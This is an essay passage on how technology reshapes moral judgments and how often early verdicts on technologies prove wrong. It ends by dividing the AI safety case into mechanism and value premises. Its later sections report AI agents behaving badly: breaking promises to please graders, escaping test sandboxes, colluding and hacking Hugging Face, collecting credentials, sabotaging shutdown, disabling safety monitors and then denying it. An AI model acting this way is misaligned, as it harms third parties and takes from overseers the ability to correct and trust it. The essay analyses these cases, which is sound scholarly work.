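People most often judge an early verdict by later opinion, but the technology may have helped to form that opinion. In *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future*, a lecture to a Cambridge society called the Heretics, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) argued that people treat every great physical invention as a blasphemy and every biological invention as a perversion. A biological invention, he said, tends to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual". His example was milk. A cow produces it for her calf, and drinking it seems indecent once we imagine drinking any of her other secretions. Yet his audience thought milking so natural that doing it by electricity seemed slightly disgusting. Machines now milk most cows in rich countries, and hardly anyone minds.

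Haldane expected the same of ectogenesis, which means growing a baby entirely outside the womb. He imagined an essay written by a Cambridge student 150 years later. In it, the first such child is born in 1951, the Pope condemns the practice in 1960, and by the student's day fewer than 30 per cent of British children are born of women. Nobody has yet grown a human baby this way, but IVF, a much smaller step, was once scandalous and has become routine, much as he described.

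But Haldane did not say that acceptance shows that an invention is good. He added that "unquestioned beliefs and prejudices" support the ritual. He also drew his rule from inventions that had lasted, which makes acceptance look more certain than it is. His imaginary student praises selective breeding of human beings, but real eugenics lost the support it once had. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws that many respectable reformers had supported, and most people now consider those laws an outrage.

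Haldane's better argument is that morality has to change when human power does. Resignation to an epidemic was a religious virtue when nobody could stop one, but it became an offence once people understood hygiene. The value behind the old rule need not have changed, since someone who always wanted to prevent needless deaths would have had good reason to change the rule.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied a year later. Russell (1924), in *Icarus, or The Future of Science*, feared that science would make the powerful more powerful instead of making people happy. He expected physiologists to learn how to control emotions, perhaps through the glands. A state run by a few could then make its rulers' children commanding and its workers' children obedient, and "we shall have the emotions desired by our rulers". The workers would sincerely approve of the arrangement, but their approval would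 be no evidence that it was good. (The same doubt applies to approval by people whom an AI has influenced.)

Russell then considered using the same method for good. A secret society of physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with kindness. But the physiologists would have to be kind already to want to do this. Otherwise they would sell the army injections of ferocity. People who try to shape later values are guided by the values they have now, so the later values can't be a neutral check on their choice.

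Russell also held values that most readers today would reject. He thought that governments would one day sterilise people to reduce "imbecility", and called this "a most desirable object". He predicted that officials would then treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility and sterilise rebels too. He still approved of the first use of this power, even though he foresaw how it would grow.

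### What changes when morals change

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs. It can give people new options, make a choice easier or harder, make new relationships possible, alter what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift power between them, and change how people see a situation. Danaher and Sætra describe what people believe and do, and leave open whether moral truth ever changes.

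Contraception is their main example of a technology that changes the risk of an existing choice. Without it, a sexually active woman's chance of becoming pregnant in a year could exceed 85 per cent, and effective methods cut this to less than 5 per cent. Sex outside marriage became much less risky, and the taboo against it weakened. The mechanical ventilator gave doctors a new option, which was to keep a body going after the brain had stopped working. They then had to decide whether the patient was dead and whether they could take the organs, and the idea of brain death came out of that decision.

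These changes in belief have different causes. Contraception changed the facts, so someone who had opposed sex before marriage only because it led to unwanted children could drop the objection without changing any deeper value. With cars and planes, people learned about harms that had existed for some time. Danaher and Sætra point out that long-haul holidays began to look questionable once travellers knew what the fuel did to the climate. In both cases, earlier people with the same information might well have agreed with the later view. The two standards conflict only when people's deeper values change.

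It is often hard to tell whether someone's view changed because they learned something or because their feelings shifted. Someone who opposed IVF in 1972 for fear of deformed babies, and accepted it once the babies were born healthy, had learned a fact. But a person who gradually stopped feeling that a frozen embryo deserved protection may have changed their view without learning anything new.

Technology can also supply the ideas that people later use to judge it. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, gives the example of "reproductive autonomy", whose moral implications became clear only as new medical technologies arrived. People now defend IVF by appealing to reproductive autonomy, but IVF helped give that idea its present meaning.

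The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra argues in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013) that new technologies can unsettle the norms people need to decide whether the technologies are desirable. For a while there may be no settled opinion. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors studied the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death, and argue that such inventions are disruptive partly because they leave people unsure what is right.

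### Too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. In 1908, to take one of his examples, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions adapt to a technology as it spreads, and that those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to control it.

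Changing values make the dilemma worse. People who judge a technology early know little about its effects, though it has not yet influenced their values. By the time the effects are known, the people judging it have grown up with it. Even if we could still get rid of a harmful technology then, we might no longer want to.

One response is to study people as they first encounter the technology. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small screen. They found people working out new meanings of privacy as they argued, and proposed using such discussions for a modest kind of forecasting. Such forecasting can show which way values are moving, but not whether they are improving.

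The public's early reaction to a technology may not show how far its values will move. Google stopped selling Google Glass to the public in 2015, after many people had objected that wearers could film them without their knowledge. Other companies have since sold millions of camera glasses, although the older idea of privacy seemed to have prevailed in 2015. People may have learned that the glasses do less harm than they feared, or years of living among phone cameras may have made them stop objecting.

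### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster (1983) used the story to criticise utilitarianism, here the view that a society should satisfy as many of its people's wants as it can. He asked why wants should decide what is just if people adjust their wants to what they can get. On the utilitarian view, nobody loses anything when the fox goes without grapes, since he no longer wants them. Philosophers call wants adjusted in this way adaptive preferences.

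To see why this matters for technology, suppose that people rate two ways of life out of 100.

| | Life without the technology | Life with it |
|---|---|---|
| People who have never had it | 60 | 40 |
| People who grew up with it | 30 | 70 |

Each group prefers the life it has. Whether a government introduced the technology or banned it, it could later point to a population that agreed with its decision. A rating of 70 with the technology and 60 without it doesn't show that the technology is better, because the two groups may not mean the same thing by their numbers, and Russell's obedient workers might rate their lives at 100. Elster argues that if wants adapted completely, people would be satisfied with anything, so the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance on what to do.

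However, giving up a want is often sensible. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) separates several processes that writers tend to conflate. The fox who decides that the grapes are sour forms a false belief, because being out of reach doesn't make a grape sour. Someone who stops wanting the grapes while admitting that they are probably delicious avoids this mistake and will be happier for it. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who recommended it. In learned helplessness, people still want the thing but have stopped believing that their wants matter. People who have gone through any of these processes might tell a pollster that they don't mind.

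LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster was concerned with an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable. Breakey replies that many cases fall between blind habit and deliberate Stoic training, as when people tell themselves to grow up or to make the best of it.

A preference with a bad origin can still matter. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich. As an adult she loves the game, and taking it away would harm her. Similarly, people's liking for a technology is a reason not to take it from them, even if they like it only because they grew up with it, but it doesn't show that introducing the technology was a good idea.

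Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many such preferences are fully rational. As Breakey describes his test, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. The fox's preference would fail if he asked himself what evidence he had about the grapes. But the test is much worse at catching a change in values, because people reflect with the values they now have. Russell's workers, for example, could think hard about obedience and still endorse it.

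### Experience also teaches

We can't dismiss all later approval of a technology as adaptation, because then no early critic could ever be wrong about a technology that people came to like. People who live with something find out what it is like, and they find many things more bearable than they sounded and some things duller.

Asking people who have lived both ways doesn't always settle whose values to use. Patients with a colostomy, whose bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the belly, value their state of health more highly than the general public thinks they would. They might have learned that the condition is not so bad, or they might just have adapted to it. In 2006 the psychologist Dylan Smith and colleagues also asked former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. These people, who had lived both ways, valued life with a colostomy about as little as the public did.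 Either they remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients had adapted.

No single test separates learning from adaptation, but there are a few useful things to ask.

### Would informed earlier people have agreed?

If people from before the technology would have accepted the later verdict on hearing the facts, then getting used to the technology can't explain that verdict. The verdict that warming is harmful easily passes this test, because a Swedish farmer in 1896 would not have needed new values to see that drought is bad.

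News of a healthy baby is a more likely reason for Americans' acceptance of IVF than long habit, contrary to what Kass's defenders might expect. Opinion had become favourable by August 1978, when the world's only IVF child was a month old and nobody had had time to get used to the technology. Most of the adults whom Gallup polled had also been adults in 1969, when most Americans still thought IVF was against God's will. This argument applies only to ordinary IVF, since hardly anyone in 1978 was thinking about freezing embryos on a large scale or ranking them.

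The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason why the test sometimes fails altogether. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful and you can't understand until you try. You can't work out how good it would be for you, because you don't know what it is like. Their advice doesn't settle the matter, because becoming vampires changed what they want. Paul thinks some real choices have this structure, including the choice to have a first child.

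The test requires giving earlier people full information while keeping their values as they were. If part of that information is what it is like to live a certain way, they can get it only by living that way. Doing so may change their values, in which case they would no longer be judging by the values the test was meant to preserve.

This is a smaller problem for IVF than it seems, because many people in 1972 already knew what having a child was like. They could not have known what it is like to grow up with an anonymous donor for a father, or in a society where parents routinely choose among embryos. The test therefore works well for famine and disease, fairly well for ordinary IVF, and badly for a way of life that nobody has yet tried.

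The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has suggested that people whose values will change should compromise by giving some weight to their past, present and future values. We can apply this to whole generations. In the table above, the earlier group thinks the technology makes life 20 points worse, and the later group thinks it makes life 40 points better. If we trust the numbers, the technology is a net benefit whenever the later group gets more than a third of the weight. But someone still has to choose the weights, and Kass and Pinker would choose different ones.

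### Do people choose it when they can refuse?

The fox in the fable would probably stop despising the grapes if someone lowered the branch. So one way to detect sour grapes is to offer people a real alternative and see what they do.

Nobody can refuse a warmer atmosphere, so if people in 2100 say they like the climate, that will be weak evidence that warming was good. People come closest to choosing their climate when they move, and millions of Americans have moved to Florida and Arizona. Arrhenius was right that many people like warmth. But those who moved chose it for themselves, usually with air conditioning, and could move back, whereas global warming changes the climate of people who stay where they are.

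Infertile couples can refuse IVF, and many pay a lot for it, which is good evidence that they want it and don't merely put up with it. But refusing can become harder as a technology spreads. Danaher and Sætra observe that mobile phones took away the excuse of being out of the house, so people now have to explain why they didn't answer. A couple without children may likewise have to explain why they haven't tried IVF. Couples' choices are also evidence only of what they themselves want, and Kass's objection to destroying embryos did not depend on whether the parents would be satisfied.

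### Do those who bear the costs approve?

People who gain from a technology have an obvious reason to approve of it, so approval from the people it harms is stronger evidence in its favor. Warming clearly lacks that approval. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that has done very little to cause warming, led the campaign to bring the issue before the International Court of Justice, which advised in 2025 that countries have a legal duty to protect the climate. The islanders have had decades to get used to rising seas and still object to them.

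The children are the obvious people to ask about IVF, since they bear any medical risk. Most of them, like most people, are glad to be alive. But they would probably say the same even if clinics had treated them rather badly, because without IVF they would not have existed. Asking what they would have wanted done differently is more useful. Not knowing the donor was a real loss for many children of anonymous donors, and they did not simply adapt to it.

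Surrogates can also say whether they approve, though a woman who badly needs the money may have few other options. An embryo can't say, and it is harmed only if it has interests of its own, in which case it is harmed more than anyone else. Kass and his opponents disagreed about what people owe to an embryo, and nobody can decide whose approval IVF needs without first taking a side on that question.

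## How common is this kind of error?

Nobody has counted how often early verdicts on technology turn out wrong, though someone could in principle do so after settling whose values to use. Several researchers have checked large numbers of old predictions, but they nearly always scored whether an invention or an effect arrived, and hardly ever whether the forecaster was right to welcome or fear it. Their results are still useful, because a verdict depends on effects, and people seem to be worse at predicting effects than inventions.

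### Machines and their effects

The best evidence is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), in which the historian George Wise compared predictions Americans had made in those years with what had happened since. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a sceptical review of expert forecasting, gives the number of predictions as 1,556. Wise counted a prediction as fulfilled if it had come true or was on its way to coming true, and fewer than half met that standard. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself.

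In a sample this large, a small gap can be statistically significant. If half the predictions were about machines and half about effects, and roughly 40 per cent came true, a gap of five percentage points would pass the usual significance test.

Some gap is also unavoidable, because a machine that never arrives can't have the predicted effect. Suppose half of the predicted machines arrive, and forecasters are right about the effects of four-fifths of those. They will be right about 50 per cent of the machines but only 40 per cent of the effects, even though they understand effects rather well. To find out whether people who get the mechanism right then get the effects wrong, a scorer has to count only the machines that arrived.

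Wise also found that experts did little better than anyone else. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. (Armstrong reports a slight advantage for people with experience in the field, so the two accounts don't quite agree, but on either one the advantage is small.)

### What people expected of the telephone

The American political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied a single invention in more depth. His book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) covers predictions made between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and the Second World War. Pool drew on the papers of the people who built the telephone system and on the writings of journalists, historians and sociologists.

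The people who built the telephone system made the best forecasts. In 1878 most telephones came in pairs joined by a single wire, but Bell wrote to his backers in London about a network of cables that would connect houses and shops through a central office. Bell and the managers who followed him knew what the equipment could do and asked who would pay for it, and Pool thought this combination explained much of their success. They could also make their forecasts come true by building what they had predicted, which most of Wise's experts could not. The people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were mainly journalists and reformers, who knew little about telephones or policing. Historians and social scientists made very few significant forecasts.

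But the builders did not reliably predict what the telephone would do for humanity. In 1891 John J. Carty, later chief engineer of AT&T, wrote that telephones might one day work without wires, and he predicted a world telephone system. He was right about both. He also expected the system to join everyone "into one brotherhood" and bring peace on earth (Elon University reprints the passage from Janna Quitney Anderson's *Imagining the Internet*, 2005). Telephone service between New York and London opened in 1927, and the Second World War began twelve years later. Carty may still have been right to welcome the telephone, but not because it would bring peace.

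Several of the predictions in Anderson's summary of Pool's book seem to contradict each other, such as the predictions that the telephone would help criminals and that it would help the police. Often both were right. Householders used the telephone to call the police, and bookmakers used it to take bets. The telephone made skyscrapers practical, because without it messengers would have filled the lifts, but it also made it easier to live and work far from the city centre. People could discuss private business without putting it in writing, but the operator and the neighbours on a shared line could listen in.

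A scorer could mark both an optimist and a pessimist correct about privacy and still not know whose value judgment was right. That depends on how large each effect was, which the forecasters seldom specified.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) assessed these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, using a method that Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating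 was at least "Okay".

About 45 of the 100 passed. In computing and communication, around 80 per cent passed, and no other field did better than 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to unusually steady trends in computing, such as the regular growth in the number of components on a chip. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign of huge overconfidence.

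The panel's scale measures whether an innovation arrived, so it can't show whether people were right to want it. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, and it would have received the same rating if computers had harmed the businesses that bought them.

Scoring forecasts by whether the technology arrived can even hide this kind of error. One of the four worst-rated forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, although the mechanism works. In 1962 American engineers used a single bomb to dig a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert, and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The physicist Edward Teller promoted the idea and wanted to blast out a harbour in Alaska. The idea failed largely because people would not accept the fallout. Teller may well have got the mechanism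 right and the value judgment wrong, but scoring by arrival groups nuclear excavation with human hibernation, which nobody knows how to do.

### Fears that faded

Fears about new media look like a better source of value judgments, since people who raise an alarm usually say plainly that something is bad. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) describes a four-stage cycle to explain why such alarms keep returning. People become worried about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can finish, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

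Orben's examples include two kinds of fear. In one, the predicted effect never appeared. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, which they consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She thought the dramas made children nervous and damaged their sleep and general health. Hardly anyone now believes that radio did this to a generation. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped to bring in laws restricting them. The historian Carol Tilley later compared his book with his notes and found that he had altered his cases. Adolescent aggression also remained a problem after the laws were introduced, though this is weak evidence against him because comics could have been one cause among many. Because critics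 like these were wrong about the facts, their cases are no evidence of how often people correctly predict an effect but misjudge its value.

With the other kind of fear, the predicted effect occurred but people stopped minding it. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America complained of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". She was right that broadcasting would enter the home and that parents would struggle to control it. The time children spent on media also rose, from about 10 hours a week in 1934 to more than 14 hours of television alone fifty years later. British children now spend about 20 hours a week online. Yet Orben suggests that many of today's parents would be delighted if their children listened to radio dramas instead of looking at their phones.

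Both kinds of fear now seem quaint, so asking only whether people still worry won't distinguish them. According to Orben, evidence rarely settles a panic because attention shifts to the next technology. A fear that faded may therefore have been mistaken, correct about a tolerable harm, or correct and forgotten. Fears about television violence are still hard to classify. An American task force concluded that it contributed to violence in society, although an earlier British study had found no increase in aggression. Researchers also tend to ask what a technology does to all children before they ask which children and which programmes, and an average effect near zero can hide real harm to a few.

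### Why nobody can give a rate

Studies of even simple predictions, such as those about a technology's arrival, have found very different success rates. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews the few studies of long-range forecasts. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that about 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. In another study, 13 of 18 long-range predictions (72 per cent) were judged correct. Muehlhauser commissioned the researchers behind the 2013 study to examine at least 400 long-range forecasts. The resulting report, by Bryce Space and Technology, found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than twenty.

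One problem is that Bryce scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, a forecaster said that three stations for communicating with spacecraft would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Bryce marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the report, advises against drawing any major conclusion from it.

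In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser lists other obstacles to scoring long-range forecasts, and most of them are worse for value judgments. Forecasters seldom say how confident they are, so a score of 50 per cent could come from someone who expected to be right half the time or from someone who was nearly certain. Scorers also usually have no simple method to compare forecasts against, so they can't tell a good forecaster from one who made easy predictions, such as saying in 1900 that cleaner water would be a good thing. And few forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little reason to be careful.

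Many forecasters never say whether what they predict would be good or bad. Kahn and Wiener's list, for example, mostly names things that would exist. Other predictions may hint at a judgment in a single word, as when people said that the telephone would cause a "decline" in the art of writing. A scorer who reads approval or disapproval into such wording is partly guessing.

Scorers also apply the values of their own time, so a verdict's score can depend on the decade in which they check it. They may be too lenient toward whatever they know well. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

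### How famous cases mislead

People also tend to remember the unusual cases, which makes it hard to estimate how common the error is. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Believers list forecasts that look prescient, and sceptics list embarrassing failures. Something similar happened when the programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists. Those from an independent list all did badly, with Ray Kurzweil scoring 7 per cent, while the ones who did well were people Luu had picked from memory.

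People like to retell wrong verdicts because they are ironic. A chemist who discovers global warming and looks forward to it makes a better story than an engineer who says that chlorinated water will prevent typhoid and is rightly pleased. Suppose that 1,000 early analysts got the mechanism right, but 50 of them reached the wrong verdict. Suppose also that historians retell 40 per cent of the wrong verdicts but only 2 per cent of the right ones. Readers would then come across 20 wrong verdicts and 19 right ones, and would conclude that about half of such analysts get the verdict wrong, when the true figure is one in twenty. The table repeats the calculation for other true error rates.

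| True share of wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts retold | Right verdicts retold | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 83% |

In general, if historians are k times as likely to retell a wrong verdict as a right one, then

apparent odds = k × true odds

and k is 20 here. Nobody knows the real value of k, so nobody can work backwards from the famous cases. If half of them are wrong verdicts, the true rate is about 17 per cent when k is 5, and about 1 per cent when k is 100. The cases of Arrhenius, Gatling and Kass can therefore show that such errors happen and how they happen, but they can't show how often.

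### A study that could measure it

To avoid this bias, researchers must choose cases without knowing how they turned out. They could begin with a fixed archive, such as every issue of one magazine from 1900 to 1950. Elon University and the Pew Internet project have built such an archive of predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995, and early writing on AI safety could supply another. They would then draw predictions at random and keep those in which the author explains what a technology will do and says whether that will be good. They would have to include technologies that people abandoned, or the sample would miss cases like Teller's.

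Separate groups should score the mechanism, the effects and the verdict, without seeing one another's scores. Otherwise, someone who knows that Arrhenius welcomed global warming might judge his physics more harshly. The group scoring effects would need to estimate what would have happened without the technology. The group scoring verdicts would use the actual effects and the author's stated reasons to judge whether the author would have changed their mind. It would record separately whether people today agree with the verdict, since that is a different standard. Together, the scores would show which wrong verdicts are impact errors and which are disputes about weights.

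The Bryce study's openness is a useful model. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published spreadsheets of their sources, forecasts and evidence, so anyone who disagrees with their scoring can redo it.

The sample would have to be large, but collecting it is feasible. If the true error rate is around 10 per cent, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 140 usable cases. Perhaps one prediction in ten comes with a clear verdict, and perhaps half of those have the mechanism right. Researchers would then need to read about 2,800 predictions, less than twice as many as Wise examined in the 1970s. They would also have to report the cases on which the scorers could not agree. With 14 clear errors and 20 disputed cases out of 140, they could say only that the rate lies between 10 and 24 per cent, before allowing for chance.

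## Which parts of the AI safety case are about mechanism and which about value?

Early writing on AI safety would suit such a study because it contains both an account of what advanced AI would do and a judgment that the result would be a disaster. The AI safety case is the argument that advanced AI may escape human control with catastrophic results, and that its development therefore needs strong safeguards or delay.

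Yudkowsky (2006), a co-founder of MIRI, gave an early statement of the distinction between mechanism and value in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He warned AI builders about technical failure, in which the AI doesn't work as they expect, and philosophical failure, in which it does what they intended but they intended the wrong thing. For example, programmers might build an AI to bring about communism because they believe communism will make people happy. People who warn about AI can likewise be wrong about the mechanism or the value judgment.

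Written out in full, the case has eight premises.

1. AI will come to exceed human ability at most of the work that gives people power.
2. Training may give an AI goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Most goals give an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Humans may then lose control of their future.
5. Human extinction would be very bad.
6. Losing control would be very bad even if everyone lived.
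7. What misaligned AIs would do or experience has little worth.
8. The benefits lost through delay are smaller than the risk that delay avoids.

Premises 1 to 4 describe the mechanism, and premises 5 to 7 are value judgments. Premise 8 involves both. How much risk a delay avoids is a question of fact, but comparing that risk with the lost benefits requires judging how much each matters.

### From ability to loss of control

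The first premise is the oldest. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then far surpass human intelligence.

Ability alone does no harm, though. Yudkowsky made fun of the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. That argument leaves out what the AI would be trying to do, and he found the same gap in the argument that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could overwhelm human resistance.

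His chapter explains how an AI might end up with the wrong goal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, then building in a desire for more of it. Yudkowsky replied that a network trained on smiling faces might respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of a smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Once the AI was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

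In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. If this claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is right, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily have good goals. Some sceptics accept part of this. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it can't show which goals training will produce.

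The third premise comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals from change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom put the point in terms of usefulness. Whatever an agent wants to achieve in the future, it will usually have a better chance if it still exists, still wants the same thing and has more resources. He developed this argument further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

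Suppose an AI is partway through a task, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will shut it down before it finishes. If it leaves the off switch alone, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it disables the switch, it succeeds unless someone catches and stops it. Disabling the switch therefore improves its chances whenever the risk of being caught and stopped is below 10 per cent, whether the task is to cure a disease or to count sand. An AI that also wanted to obey people would have a reason to leave the switch alone. But an AI without that wish would do so only while people were watching closely, so its good behaviour under supervision would reveal little about how it would act once it was harder to catch.

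### Losing influence without a takeover

If each of the four mechanism premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 41 per cent. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to losing control that requires neither unintended goals nor a grab for power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems can't run without human work, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to do it. A government funded by taxes on wages needs healthy, educated workers, but one funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to care about them.

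Competition would drive the change, because firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that let faster and cheaper AI systems decide. The winners could spend their profits to shape laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. In the milder version, people stay rich through investments or state payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, and the process could end in human extinction.

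Earlier machines did not have this effect. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, because displaced workers or their descendants found other jobs, as the weavers' grandchildren did. If AI can also do the new jobs, the experience of those workers is a poor guide to what will happen this time.

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this account leaves out resistance, because it has feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. He expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it, perhaps with serious conflict before the most advanced systems arrive. He compares this to a bank run, in which people's beliefs about what is coming change what happens.

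History partly supports him, since unions and factory laws helped shorten the working week. But unions had power because factories needed workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. People would keep the vote after losing their jobs, so the outcome depends largely on whether governments would still answer to people whose work and taxes they no longer needed, and nobody has yet seen a government in that position.

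### How the mechanism has fared

AI is already better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, programming and computer security. The best new evidence is about unintended goals.

Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour doesn't show which it has learned as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

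In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. They then gave the copies a programming task in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by breaking that promise.

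| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, gave a similar result. The team also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 tests, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests but mixed in the other two.

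This is good evidence that training can produce a goal nobody intended. It is weaker evidence for the later premises, because a model that pursues high scores doesn't necessarily seek power. OpenAI adds safety training before it releases a model, but Højmark and colleagues worry that this may not remove the problem, since a model that correctly predicts what the safety graders will reward will pass.

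Models have also misbehaved outside such experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents the company was testing got out of their isolated environments, began working together without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The main cause was cheating, as the agents were looking for answers to their test questions. Nearly all the questions they discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents stopped working on their own questions and began collecting passwords and other access that might be useful to the group, which closely resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

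*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks earlier training had probably rewarded successful cheating, because the scoring programs gave credit for any cheating they failed to detect.

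Other developers have had similar trouble. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which answers the objection that researchers only find misbehaviour they have provoked.

The evidence on shutdown comes from a contrived test. In 2025 Palisade Research found that o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have switched it off before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when it was told to allow the shutdown.

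Some of these incidents may have a harmless explanation. In two cases from October 2026, agents doing routine programming disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, which had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off the safety alerts. It may have taken the instruction too far. The other agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project, which could have been carelessness, but it then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI has not decided whether the agents were overzealous or trying to evade monitoring, and admits it has no satisfying explanation yet.

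The difference affects what to do next, because clearer instructions might fix an overzealous agent, while one that wants to avoid monitoring would look for another way to do so. But the third premise never required malice, and an agent that switches off a monitor by mistake also stops the monitoring.

People did not permanently lose control in any of these incidents. In July, OpenAI stopped the test runs after a security alert, and people can still retrain or delete the models involved. The incidents show that agents can escape particular controls for days or weeks, which is necessary for the fourth premise to hold but far from sufficient.

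### What the early writers got wrong

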